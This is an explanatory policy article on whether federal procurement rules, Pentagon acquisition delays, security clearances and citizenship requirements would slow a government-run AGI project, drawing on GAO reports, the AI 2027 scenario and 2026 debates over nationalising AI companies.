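# Would Bureaucracy Slow a Government-Run AGI Project, and Would That Make It Safer?

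## Why might a government build AGI more slowly than a company?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some writers use a slightly stricter definition. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead the effort to build it. As of early December 2026, no government openly runs a rival project at their level, but people in Washington and in the industry have argued for several years about a government-run AGI project. In such a project, officials would decide what to build, who builds it and under what rules, regardless of who legally owns the laboratory.

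Many writers on government-run AGI assume that the state would be slow, partly because it may lack state capacity, the ability to carry out what it decides to do. *The National Security Case for Public AI* calls for more federal spending on infrastructure and staff, but Lockwood, in notes on the paper, objects that the government cannot "invest" its human capacity problems away.

The other part concerns bureaucratic friction, meaning delay caused by rules and procedures that nobody designed to slow AI, such as competitive bidding, pay scales and background checks. A project could easily have a lot of friction without any deliberate pauses, which are decisions to stop or slow down for a stated reason such as a failed safety test. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to include such pauses, with risk thresholds at which development must halt and checkpoints that the team can pass only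 by showing that the next step is safe.

### The forms state control could take

How many federal rules a project must follow depends on its legal form. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda of research questions, mentions nationalising the existing developers, setting up a separate government project, and forming a public-private partnership. Hiring researchers and ordering chips would be very different under each.

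Outright ownership brings the most rules. If the government bought, seized or founded a laboratory and ran it as an agency, the researchers would be federal employees, hired through civil service procedures and paid on scales with a legal ceiling. Purchases would fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main code for federal buying, which gives losing bidders a right to protest. Congress would approve funding, usually one year at a time. Anyone handling secrets would need a security clearance, which requires a background investigation. Politics could add further conditions. The *Washington Examiner*'s *The government has no business in AI* predicts that some future administration will insist on union labour or American-made equipment, making a public data centre cost more than a private one and take far longer to build. This is a guess, and the article gives no figures to support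 it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private firms to serve national defence needs while leaving their owners in place. Hastings-Woodhouse highlights the executive's powers under the Act to compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Together, these powers might let the government reserve so much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) that nobody outside the official project could train a leading model. That would come close to nationalisation without a change of ownership. A literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but it is disputed whether it would work without the backing of Congress or the courts. A firm under such orders would keep its own staff, salaries and suppliers, so civil service and government purchasing rules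 would mostly not apply to it, and delays would be more likely to come from lawsuits.

In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government provides the money and a university or company runs the lab. Nearly all of the Department of Energy's national laboratories work this way, including Los Alamos. The staff are not civil servants, and the operator can pay them more than civil servants earn, although the department reviews the salaries it reimburses. Clearance requirements apply in full to classified work, and the contract requires the operator to follow the department's own orders on security, safety and purchasing.

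Finally, the state could leave the companies private and direct them closely through contracts. The number of rules would then depend on what officials and company lawyers agreed. Most forecasters who expect a government project expect something like this. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the research organisation Forethought, treats nationalisation as a matter of degree and describes the lower degrees as particularly likely. So the rules would burden a project most if the state owned it outright, which is the arrangement these forecasters least expect.

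### The argument for a brake

People who find the thought of a slow government comforting are relying on more than slowness, because their argument holds only if six claims are true.

1. **The state takes control of the leading project.** It might never do so, or it might get heavily involved without merging or running anything. Forethought points to defence contracts and public-private partnerships as ways of doing that.
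2. **Its usual rules apply.** Congress or the president might waive them, or choose a legal form that they barely touch.
3. **The rules bind on something AI progress depends on.** Slow office leases would not matter much. Slow access to chips or researchers would, unless AI systems had already taken over most of the research.
4. **The project slows overall.** Merging several companies' compute could speed the work up by more than the paperwork slows it down.
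5. **People use the extra time well.** Months spent waiting for a purchase order do not produce safety research unless someone is doing safety research in the meantime.
6. **No rival overtakes.** If the project's lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, is shorter than the delay, somebody else gets there first.

Any of the argument's six steps could fail even if the others hold, and later sections test them. If each step had a fairly generous 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 26% chance. That figure is only an illustration, and it is probably too low in one respect, because slowness comes in degrees and a partial slowdown might do some good.

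The consequences of failure also differ a lot. If the state never takes over, or waives its rules, AI development continues at roughly the same speed as it would have anyway. If the project slows but nobody uses the extra time, AGI comes later and is no safer. If a less careful rival overtakes the project, the slowdown has made matters worse. Someone could therefore be quite sure that government is slow and still not know whether that is good.

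### Where the expectation came from, and who disputes it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to bring the idea of a state AGI project into general discussion. In *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought that startups could not protect their models from Chinese espionage, that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful, and that commercial competition would push companies to neglect safety. He considered literal nationalisation possible but unnecessary. He expected a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture that the laboratories would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

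Aschenbrenner expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and cited the early history of the atomic bomb as a precedent. After Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, worth about $135,000 today. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, and Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that the authorities' slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. But Aschenbrenner expected the delay to come before the project started. Once the government acted, he predicted, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed. Still, he called the project's competence perhaps the most important unknown, and complained that hardly anyone had worked on it.

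While officials hesitate to start a government project, companies keep building AI at their own pace. A late start therefore delays government control but doesn't slow AI progress.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes its stated purpose as "racing to and acquiring" the capability, so the commissioners evidently did not expect government to slow the project. Critics mostly objected to using the Manhattan Project as the model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led. By their figures, each project cost about 0.4% of US output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. They feared that secrecy would erode public trust and that a race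 of mega-projects would favour China, which is good at building power stations and data centres quickly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) forecasts bureaucratic delays even when the military uses a faster type of contract. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, based on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In late 2026, the Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain, but integration is slow because of "the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". A note specifies an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which is exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules, with a top-priority "DX" rating. The note adds that this type of contract was chosen mainly to be concrete.

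In the scenario AI 2027, someone in the administration raises the idea of nationalising OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, in February 2027. The president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, reply that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president settles for stricter security terms in the company's contract, but they come too late to stop China from stealing its model. By May the contract requires everyone who works on the models to have a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the applications, and most employees are cleared in time. Some foreigners, people with suspect politics and AI safety sympathisers lose their places, the last group because the government regards them as likely whistleblowers. In October a joint committee of officials and executives takes over supervision. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief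 executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

In *AI 2027*, red tape never slows OpenBrain's research much, though it does slow the military's use of the product. The company loses staff to the clearance rule, but AI systems do so much of the work by then that the loss is "only somewhat costly". The rule also removes some of the people who might have used a delay well. By late summer the Chinese competitor is only two months behind, which is as long as employees had to get their clearances.

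In one of the scenario's two endings, the project slows down because the committee deliberately chooses to slow it, in a 6–4 vote. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* says this step succeeds legally because the companies' leaders cooperate, bringing no lawsuits and accepting token payments. In the other ending, the American and Chinese governments waive red tape in special zones for factories and laboratories. A scenario cannot show how real agencies would behave, but *AI 2027* does not depict bureaucracy slowing the research.

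Forethought considers the same question without using a story and reaches no firm answer. It assumes that a single Western project would probably be more bureaucratic than several competing ones, and that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. It weighs these drawbacks against the gain from combining compute. China might also respond by speeding up its own work or trying to slow the Americans, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, and without estimates nobody can say whether the net effect would be to speed up or slow down development.

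Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, is much more certain. His post *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026) responded to the June order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's two strongest models by listing constraints on the US government. The government needs the leading companies to stay in business and their share offerings to go reasonably well. It wants to use access to models as a source of power abroad, it has to stay ahead of China, and it can issue only restrictions that it can enforce. Chinese and open-source models also keep improving. The fifth constraint is that "USG cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively."

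Cowen gives no mechanism or historical case for this claim, and "effectively" could refer to speed, quality or commercial sense. His other constraints suggest a possible mechanism. He notes that foreigners make up a significant share of the companies' best staff and that restrictions make them harder to recruit. Cowen discloses in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, an article on the same order, that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. This is relevant to his claim but no reason to dismiss it.

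Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the argument that Cowen leaves out. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that markets discover what works by letting many firms try things and fail. Under state control, officials would choose the firms and the technical approaches, review procedures would multiply, and companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. He adds that bureaucracies are good at preserving existing structures, that central control would throw away America's advantage over China, and that a government with a hand in AI models would be tempted to censor them.

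Thierer's evidence comes largely from regulated industries. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, found the agency so captive to the airlines that he helped to abolish it. This case shows how regulation can protect incumbents for decades, but it is weaker evidence about a crash programme with one technical goal and a president who wants results. Thierer also cites a recent case that seems more relevant, in which the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government that controls an AI laboratory may likewise want jobs in particular places, and such aims could slow the work even if Congress waived every purchasing rule.

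*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), which defends public AI, accepts as valid the objection that bureaucracies move slowly and cannot attract talent, but answers it with the examples of GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that public institutions can produce extraordinary technology, but they are weaker evidence that those institutions can do so quickly. Hubble is an awkward choice because it reached orbit years behind schedule with a misshapen mirror.

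### How the question became live in 2026

Until this year the argument was mostly hypothetical. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because the demand covered fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. According to Mauldin Economics, an investment newsletter, federal agencies were then ordered to stop using Anthropic's models, and a court fight was still going on in the summer. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, which Just Security, a law and policy journal, links to later suspicions that the government was singling Anthropic out. The episode showed that the administration was willing to coerce a leading AI company, but it is little evidence of whether officials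 could run one, since the main sanction was to stop using the company's models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was considering the same possibility by March. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes him as saying, "It might be better if building AGI were a government project," and reports that he had long thought so.

Senator Bernie Sanders then proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Days later, on 5 June, President Trump told reporters that the government might also take stakes in such companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, in *Fortune*). "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. His own AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned against this kind of fusion between companies and the state, in a passage that Thierer quotes with approval. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that Sanders's plan to make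 companies give up half their stock would probably breach the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

The Sanders plan matters less for speed than its size suggests. Half the shares would give the government money and many votes, but would not by themselves turn researchers into civil servants or put chip orders out to federal tender. Most of the government's usual rules would apply only after it used those votes to take over the running of the laboratory, and no such takeover has happened. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026; not the Sanders behind the plan), supports public ownership only if there is a failure in the market. In November the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still trying to interest the American left in expropriation. Readers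 took his column for a bailout plan, and his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), had to explain that it was not.

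## How much do procurement rules delay government software and computing?

If the state took over a laboratory and ran it as an agency, the laboratory's next order of chips would become a federal purchase. The most likely buyer is the Pentagon, whose record is also the best documented, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews its most expensive programmes every year. That record is bad, but the delays that GAO traces directly to budgets and contracts mostly last months, while those it traces to poor planning and unfinished technology last years. Procurement rules might therefore slow an AGI project less than the overall delay figures suggest.

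### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose the Pentagon wants a new computing cluster to train AI models but has no money set aside for it and no contract it can use.

The first step is to write down what the cluster must do. For a large system, the military service that wants it has traditionally drafted this requirement and sent it to a joint review. The review officially took about three months, not counting the time the service spent writing and revising. The department ordered an overhaul of the process in 2025.

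Then the project needs money, and the Pentagon starts planning each year's budget about two years before the year begins, so an idea that misses one cycle has to wait for the next. Congress often fails to pass the budget on time and keeps agencies going with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds spending at the previous year's level and forbids new programmes. In 2025, a continuing resolution caused the Army to order launchers for a battery of hypersonic missiles six months late, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), though the Army did not expect this to change when soldiers would get the battery.

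Once an agency has the money for a large purchase, the law usually requires it to publish a notice at least 15 days before issuing the solicitation (the document that invites bids), and then to give companies at least 30 days to reply. There is no fixed time limit for choosing the winner. Among 129 weapons contracts that federal auditors examined in 2018, the time from solicitation to award ranged from under a month to over four years.

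A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. If the bidder files promptly, the agency must usually stop work on the contract until the decision, unless it certifies that the need is urgent. The bidder can also sue, and courts have no such deadline.

Finally, before the cluster can run on a government network, an official has to sign an authorisation to operate, which accepts the remaining security risks on the government's behalf. The testing and paperwork commonly take several months to more than a year. An agency can save much of that time by accepting another agency's existing approval.

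If done one after another, these steps would take very roughly three to five years, including about two years of waiting for money. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every year, so a requirement that named a particular chip would be out of date long before delivery. However, officials can overlap the steps, and a project with its own appropriation and an existing contract would skip the longest ones. An AGI project could buy most of what it needs through an existing contract of some sort.

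| What the project buys | Likely federal route | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | An order under an existing contract with a computer maker or reseller | Getting the money. After that an order can go out in weeks, and the government waits for delivery like any other customer |
| Data centres | Building on federal land, or leasing from a private owner | Congress approves large military building projects one by one. Connecting the power slows private builders too |
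| Cloud services | Orders under the Pentagon's contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Security approval, especially for classified work |
| Data | Licences from owners, or records that agencies already hold | Negotiating rights, and applying privacy and secrecy rules |

The Pentagon took more than four years to obtain the cloud contract in the table. In July 2018 it invited bids for JEDI, a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Oracle protested before the bids were due, and lost. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, Amazon sued the following month, and in February 2020 a judge ordered the work to stop. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, and in December 2022 it signed a replacement with four companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Much of the trouble came from the decision to have only one winner, which gave every loser a reason to challenge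 the contract. A project that gave all its work to one frontier laboratory would give the others a similar reason to challenge it.

### Twelve years to deliver

GAO's July assessment covers 104 weapon programmes, on which the Pentagon plans to spend over $2.4 trillion. Seventy-five are large traditional programmes, 23 are on a faster route and six have not formally begun. For the traditional programmes, the average time from start to first usable capability has risen to just over 12 years.

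Some headlines reported this as a 12-year delay, including Army Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). But a programme that was planned to take 12 years and did so would be on time. Actual delays are usually shorter, though they can still be long. The Navy's newest group of destroyers is 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 a year earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

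The 12-year figure also seems to reflect forecasts more than results. In GAO's breakdown, the 43 programmes that have delivered took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have yet to deliver and are forecast to take an average of 149 months. The remaining 15 have no delivery date or a classified one. GAO expects the average to rise because several late programmes have not yet reported a new date.

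The assessment does not measure how much of this time rules take up, but its reviews of individual programmes give some idea. The continuing resolution delayed the Army's hypersonic battery by six months. A new short-range air defence missile lost three months because Congress provided less money than the Army had asked for. Plans can also pile up awaiting approval. Breaking Defense reports that by October 2025 the Air Force had approved only seven of about 80 certification plans for the new presidential aircraft. Far more often, GAO blames delays on immature technology, failed tests, changing designs, supply shortages or a lack of skilled workers.

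Rules do more damage indirectly. The Pentagon usually follows what GAO calls linear development, in which officials fix the requirements, cost and schedule years ahead and then measure the contractor against them, even if the technology has since changed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) attributes this to the budget process, which makes officials seek long-range commitments before they understand what they are buying, and then spend the money quickly so that no other programme takes it. GAO calls the result "fail slow". By contrast, the successful companies it has studied review the case for each product at least every six months, drop ideas that are not working, and hold back most of the money until a basic version of the product has proved successful.

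A fixed design would probably harm an AGI project more than it harms a warship, because AI researchers change their methods so often. Even if its chips arrived on time, the project could spend years training the wrong kind of model.

### The fast track and unfinished technology

The Pentagon already has a route meant to speed up programmes, called the middle tier of acquisition. It lets a programme skip many of the usual reviews if it aims to produce a working prototype, or start delivering equipment, within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. To count as mature, a technology normally has to reach level 7 on a nine-point readiness scale, which means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 started at level 3 or 4.

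Programmes that started with unready technology often took longer than five years. On current plans, the B-52 bomber's new engines will arrive 14 years after their programme entered the fast track. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with technology at readiness level 7 or above and reached full production within five years. GAO recommended that fast-track programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

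AGI is a very immature technology, since nobody has shown that they have built it. A strict reading of GAO's advice would therefore keep an AGI project off the fast track until the hardest technical work was done. The project could avoid this by treating each new model as a separate product, as the companies do, and requiring only that it improve on the previous one.

GAO's findings on software are mixed. Fifty-one programmes reported using a modern approach, such as releasing software in small pieces and testing each one, down from 55 a year earlier. Fewer than half had a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together every day. Nearly all of the 48 programmes that GAO compared with leading companies collected comments from users or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved. A frontier laboratory already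 works in short cycles and gets customer feedback daily. Whether it continued to do so under government ownership would depend on how firmly its new managers held it to a plan.

### Two systems that never entered service

The Army began its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) program in 2018. Microsoft was the main contractor for the headset, which combines a display, sensors and a small computer worn on the body so that soldiers can fight, train and rehearse with the same equipment.

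On paper, IVAS used most of the Pentagon's fast methods. It ran on the middle tier under an other transaction agreement, the same flexible type of contract *AI 2027* gives its fictional company. Its developers worked in short cycles and collected soldiers' comments from the start. But according to GAO, the Army began production with little evidence from realistic tests. Soldiers rated the first version poorly in operational testing, and the Army never put the second version through such a test. An Army evaluation reported that the headsets were hard to wear and no better than existing equipment. The third version did not adequately fix the two main complaints, poor performance in low light and extra weight on the helmet.

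Almost 10,000 headsets of the first two versions are now obsolete and will stay in storage. In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, a newer defence company, and the production effort ended that December. The Army plans to use 400 headsets of the third version to help design a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, which is again a prototype programme. GAO's June report estimates the cost of IVAS at $1.8 billion.

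Purchasing rules explain little of this failure. The Army spent seven years on the fast track and got nothing soldiers could use, because it kept buying headsets before it knew whether they worked. IVAS is also weaker evidence about software than it looks, because software made up only about $104 million of the cost, or roughly 6%, by GAO's figures.

The new ground control system for GPS satellites is a much better test. In 2010 Raytheon won the contract to design the Next Generation Operational Control System, known as OCX, which was meant to provide better protection against hacking and jamming. It was due in 2016. That year, its rising costs triggered a Nunn-McCurdy breach (DefenseScoop, 2026), which meant the law required the Pentagon to report the overrun to Congress and justify continuing the program.

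The Pentagon continued with OCX. The first part, used for launching satellites, arrived in 2017. In July 2025, nine years after the original date, the Space Force accepted the main part from Raytheon, but it had to grant several waivers. When engineers tested OCX with the rest of the GPS network, they found more faults. According to GAO, the system could not yet correct the drift of the satellites' clocks well enough, which matters because GPS works by timing signals. Tests of untried functions, such as moving satellites between orbits, revealed further defects.

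Between September and November 2025, the Space Force ran two parallel studies, one on finishing OCX and one on improving the old system instead. They found that finishing OCX was much riskier. The Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancellation in late 2025, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme on 17 April 2026, about five months after the studies ended. U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) puts the cost at $6.27 billion, while GAO puts it at over $7 billion, perhaps partly because it converts spending into 2025 dollars. Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026) gives an earlier projection of $3.7 billion.

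Officials blamed technical problems, weak systems engineering and poor work by the contractor. GAO put more weight on fixed requirements and had warned in 2019 that the programme was neglecting users' comments. Both explanations could be right, and neither has much to do with bids or protests.

The old system still runs the GPS satellites. Because OCX was so late, the Space Force spent ten years making small upgrades to the old system, and these worked well enough to make the replacement unnecessary, although the old system still can't use some advanced features of satellites already in orbit. Lockheed Martin has a new $105 million contract to continue the work. DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract*, published in late November 2026, reports that the Space Force hopes to award the next support contract in mid-2028. Aviation Week's *U.S. Space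 Force Plans New ‘Spider’ Program For GPS Ground Ops* gives 2029 as the expected start. Even a contract to maintain working software therefore needs at least a year and a half of notice.

### Are weapons a fair comparison?

There are good reasons to doubt that an AGI project would be delayed as OCX was. Weapons and satellites have to work the first time, often in places where nobody can repair them, while an AI laboratory can abandon a failed training run and start another, or release a flawed model and correct it a month later. Many of the worst delays in the assessment come from shipyards, missile factories and flight tests, none of which an AI laboratory needs.

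The sample is also a problem, because GAO chooses programmes mainly by cost, leaves out classified ones and covers the Pentagon's business computer systems in a separate report. Expensive programmes are probably slower than average, but this matters less here because an AGI project would be one of the most expensive programmes the government had. GAO's threshold for a major programme is about $1 billion of research and development or $4.5 billion of procurement, and a single large AI data centre can cost more than that.

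I would worry more about the other side of GAO's comparison, if the aim is to judge how much slower government is than business.

The 14 model companies were chosen for their awards, reputation for innovation and financial success. Comparing the Pentagon's costliest programmes with some of the best companies in the world is bound to make the gap look wide, and the comparison includes no private firms that wasted ten years on a product.

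Government supercomputers are closer to what an AGI project would buy. The Energy Department invited bids for a group of them in April 2018 and chose the supplier of the first, Frontier, in May 2019. Frontier passed a billion billion calculations a second in May 2022, 49 months after the invitation. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. The comparison is imperfect because Frontier needed processors that did not yet exist, while xAI put chips already on sale into an empty factory. Choosing the supplier took only 13 of Frontier's 49 months, and a private buyer would have needed some of that time too, so federal procedure probably delayed the project by less than a year.

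Even a one-year delay would matter in AI, where the leader can be only a few months ahead of the next company, but it would be much shorter than a twelve-year delay.

### Faster routes

The software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's purchasing route for software, replaces the long requirements document with a short one. Under Pentagon policy, the first working release should come within about a year. In March 2025 the defense secretary made the pathway the preferred route for all software in weapons. Only three programmes in GAO's assessment were using it, up from none the year before. Two of them, a missile-warning ground system and a set of GPS receivers, had switched to it after their five years on the middle-tier route ran out. The pathway is too new to these large programmes for anyone to say how much time it saves.

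Other transaction agreements have a longer history. They can shorten the step from solicitation to award, but results after that vary a lot. The Army used one for IVAS, which failed, and another for a ground launcher that fires existing Navy missiles. Lockheed Martin won the launcher work in November 2020, and the Army had its first battery in September 2023, under three years later. In July 2025 the launcher sank a ship in an exercise with Australia. The technology seems to explain the difference, since the launcher reused missiles that already worked.

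The quickest case involves AI. The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and in July it announced agreements of the same size with Google, Anthropic and xAI. On 9 December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial AI models to about three million military, civilian and contractor staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. That was five months after the July announcement, which is very fast for a service open to the whole department. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to add ChatGPT.

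Google had already built Gemini, so the Pentagon only had to buy access and approve its security. GenAI.mil is therefore good evidence that the government can acquire a finished model quickly, but almost no evidence about whether it could develop one. It still counts against the expectation that bureaucracy would slow a government AGI project, because if the state controlled AGI through contracts with existing companies, as most forecasters expect, its purchases would look more like GenAI.mil than like OCX.

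### Reform since November 2025

The rules themselves are changing. President Trump ordered two reforms in April 2025, one of defence purchasing and one that would cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation down to what the law requires and sound buying needs. In November the Pentagon published its Acquisition Transformation Strategy. It groups related programmes into portfolios, promises more testing with real users and looks for ways to field combinations of off-the-shelf products faster. Congress added its own changes in the defence act for 2026, including a stronger preference for commercial products. (Governments have also suspended many purchasing rules in wartime.)

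It is too early to see results, so the best evidence so far concerns the plans. Much of the programme data in GAO's July assessment dates from no later than January 2026, two months after the strategy appeared. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026 under the same main title as its June report, GAO compared each service's planned reforms with the practice of leading companies. Like those companies, the services planned to give users and other interested people a say in managers' decisions. But their plans did not fully adopt short development cycles or let portfolio managers make all the trade-offs that the job requires, such as giving up one feature to deliver another sooner.

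GAO found two reasons. The services hesitated to give the managers that much power, and they had trouble coordinating the first three steps of the purchase described above (requirements, budgets and purchasing), which different offices have always run separately. An AGI project with one powerful director and a single budget would avoid much of this trouble, but its speed would then come from special treatment rather than from the reforms.

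*Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the Pentagon has resisted lasting change despite repeated reforms because its incentives favour continuity over experiment. Speed can also carry risks. Scanlon reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that cuts to the Pentagon's testing office have let weapons reach troops with undocumented faults.

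### Would more money help?

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, the Vanderbilt University paper that Lockwood criticised, starts from the danger that a government with little computing power and few AI engineers of its own will have to accept what a handful of companies offer, on their terms. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, doubts that money can solve the shortage of engineers.

GAO's assessment offers some support for each of them. In the short-range missile programme, officials did their own review and found some key technologies less mature than the contractors had reported. They could catch this only because the government had people able to check, which supports the Vanderbilt argument. On the other hand, 40 of the 48 programmes that GAO asked had trouble with staffing, even though the portfolio, worth $2.4 trillion, plainly has money. One programme lost 38% of its core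 staff in a year and replaced only a third of them.

Twenty-five programmes reported that the Pentagon's civilian hiring freeze had made it harder to recruit, and only nine reported that the skills they needed were scarce. By June 2025, more than 48,000 Pentagon employees, 6.3% of the workforce, had also won approval to leave under a government resignation scheme. Lockwood is right that spending alone does not produce staff, but much of this shortage came from government policies that a president could reverse for an AGI project in a day. His point is stronger for an AI laboratory than for a missile office, because AI researchers are much scarcer than contract officers.

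Even if the freeze were lifted, new staff would need time to become useful. One programme told GAO that it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough to contribute.

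## How would security clearances and citizenship rules limit who could work on it?

A contractor's employee now waits about eight months, on average, for a top secret clearance, and only US citizens can get one. If a government-run AGI project classified its research, these limits could hold it back more than the purchasing rules would. The effect would depend mainly on how much of the work officials classified and how many of the researchers were citizens, a figure that no frontier laboratory has published.

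### From application to access

The contractor rules matter most here because they would cover both private companies doing classified work and contractor-operated laboratories. They appear in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

The company must get a clearance before its staff do. It must be organised under US law, its top manager and security officers must hold clearances, and no foreign owner may have too much influence over it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have investors backed by foreign governments, but if such an investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough to satisfy the ownership rule. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, aims to finish vetting 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork.

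Researchers can't apply for a clearance on their own. The company must first decide that a person needs access to classified information for a particular contract, and it may not seek clearances for staff it might only need later. The researcher then gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check records and hold interviews if they need to. An official weighs the results against government-wide guidelines and grants or refuses the clearance. Researchers who are cleared sign a non-disclosure agreement.

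ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reported the latest average clearance times for contractors' staff, which DCSA had given to an industry committee.

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

At both levels the decision takes longer than the investigation, so hiring more investigators would not be enough to fix the delay.

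The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter projected times for the government as a whole, about 146 days for top secret clearances and 82 for secret. These figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases and include government employees, but they are still about twice the council's targets of 75 and 40 days. All such figures need some caution, because in December 2025 GAO reported errors in 86% of the clearance times it analysed. Agencies say they have since corrected the method that caused most of the errors.

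Many people can start sooner with interim access, which the government may grant if it has found nothing adverse about the applicant. This access normally lasts a year at most, and officials can withdraw it without appeal. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* points out that nobody publishes how long contractors wait for it. The nearest official figure is an average of 24 days for preliminary decisions in the tier that includes top secret, but these decisions allow someone to start a job, not necessarily to read secrets. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of the people vetted can start before the final decision. That estimate is based on incomplete data from agencies and includes jobs that involve no secrets.

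Two months, the deadline in *AI 2027*, would currently be very fast for a final top secret clearance, though perhaps not for an interim one. DCSA's queue has more than 152,000 cases, according to the council's supplement, so a few hundred researchers would add little to it, and officials could move them to the front without much disruption.

### Non-citizens and dual nationals

A non-citizen can sometimes get a limited access authorisation instead of a clearance, but only if they have rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorisation does not cover top secret material, intelligence, nuclear weapons data, or anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country. Non-citizens also cannot get interim access. A laboratory might use this route to keep a few specialists on secret-level work, but it could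 not staff a top secret project this way.

Permanent residents count as non-citizens under these rules, and most must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship. Turning the laboratory into a federal agency would not help them, because a 1976 executive order reserves most civil service jobs for citizens.

Dual nationals can get clearances more easily than they could before 2017. Until then, a naturalised American who kept using any right of a foreign citizenship could lose eligibility. ClearanceJobs (2017) called the relaxation of that rule the only major change in that year's new guidelines. According to ClearanceJobs (2026), dual citizenship, foreign birth and family abroad do not automatically rule anyone out today, and officials look at what the person has done.

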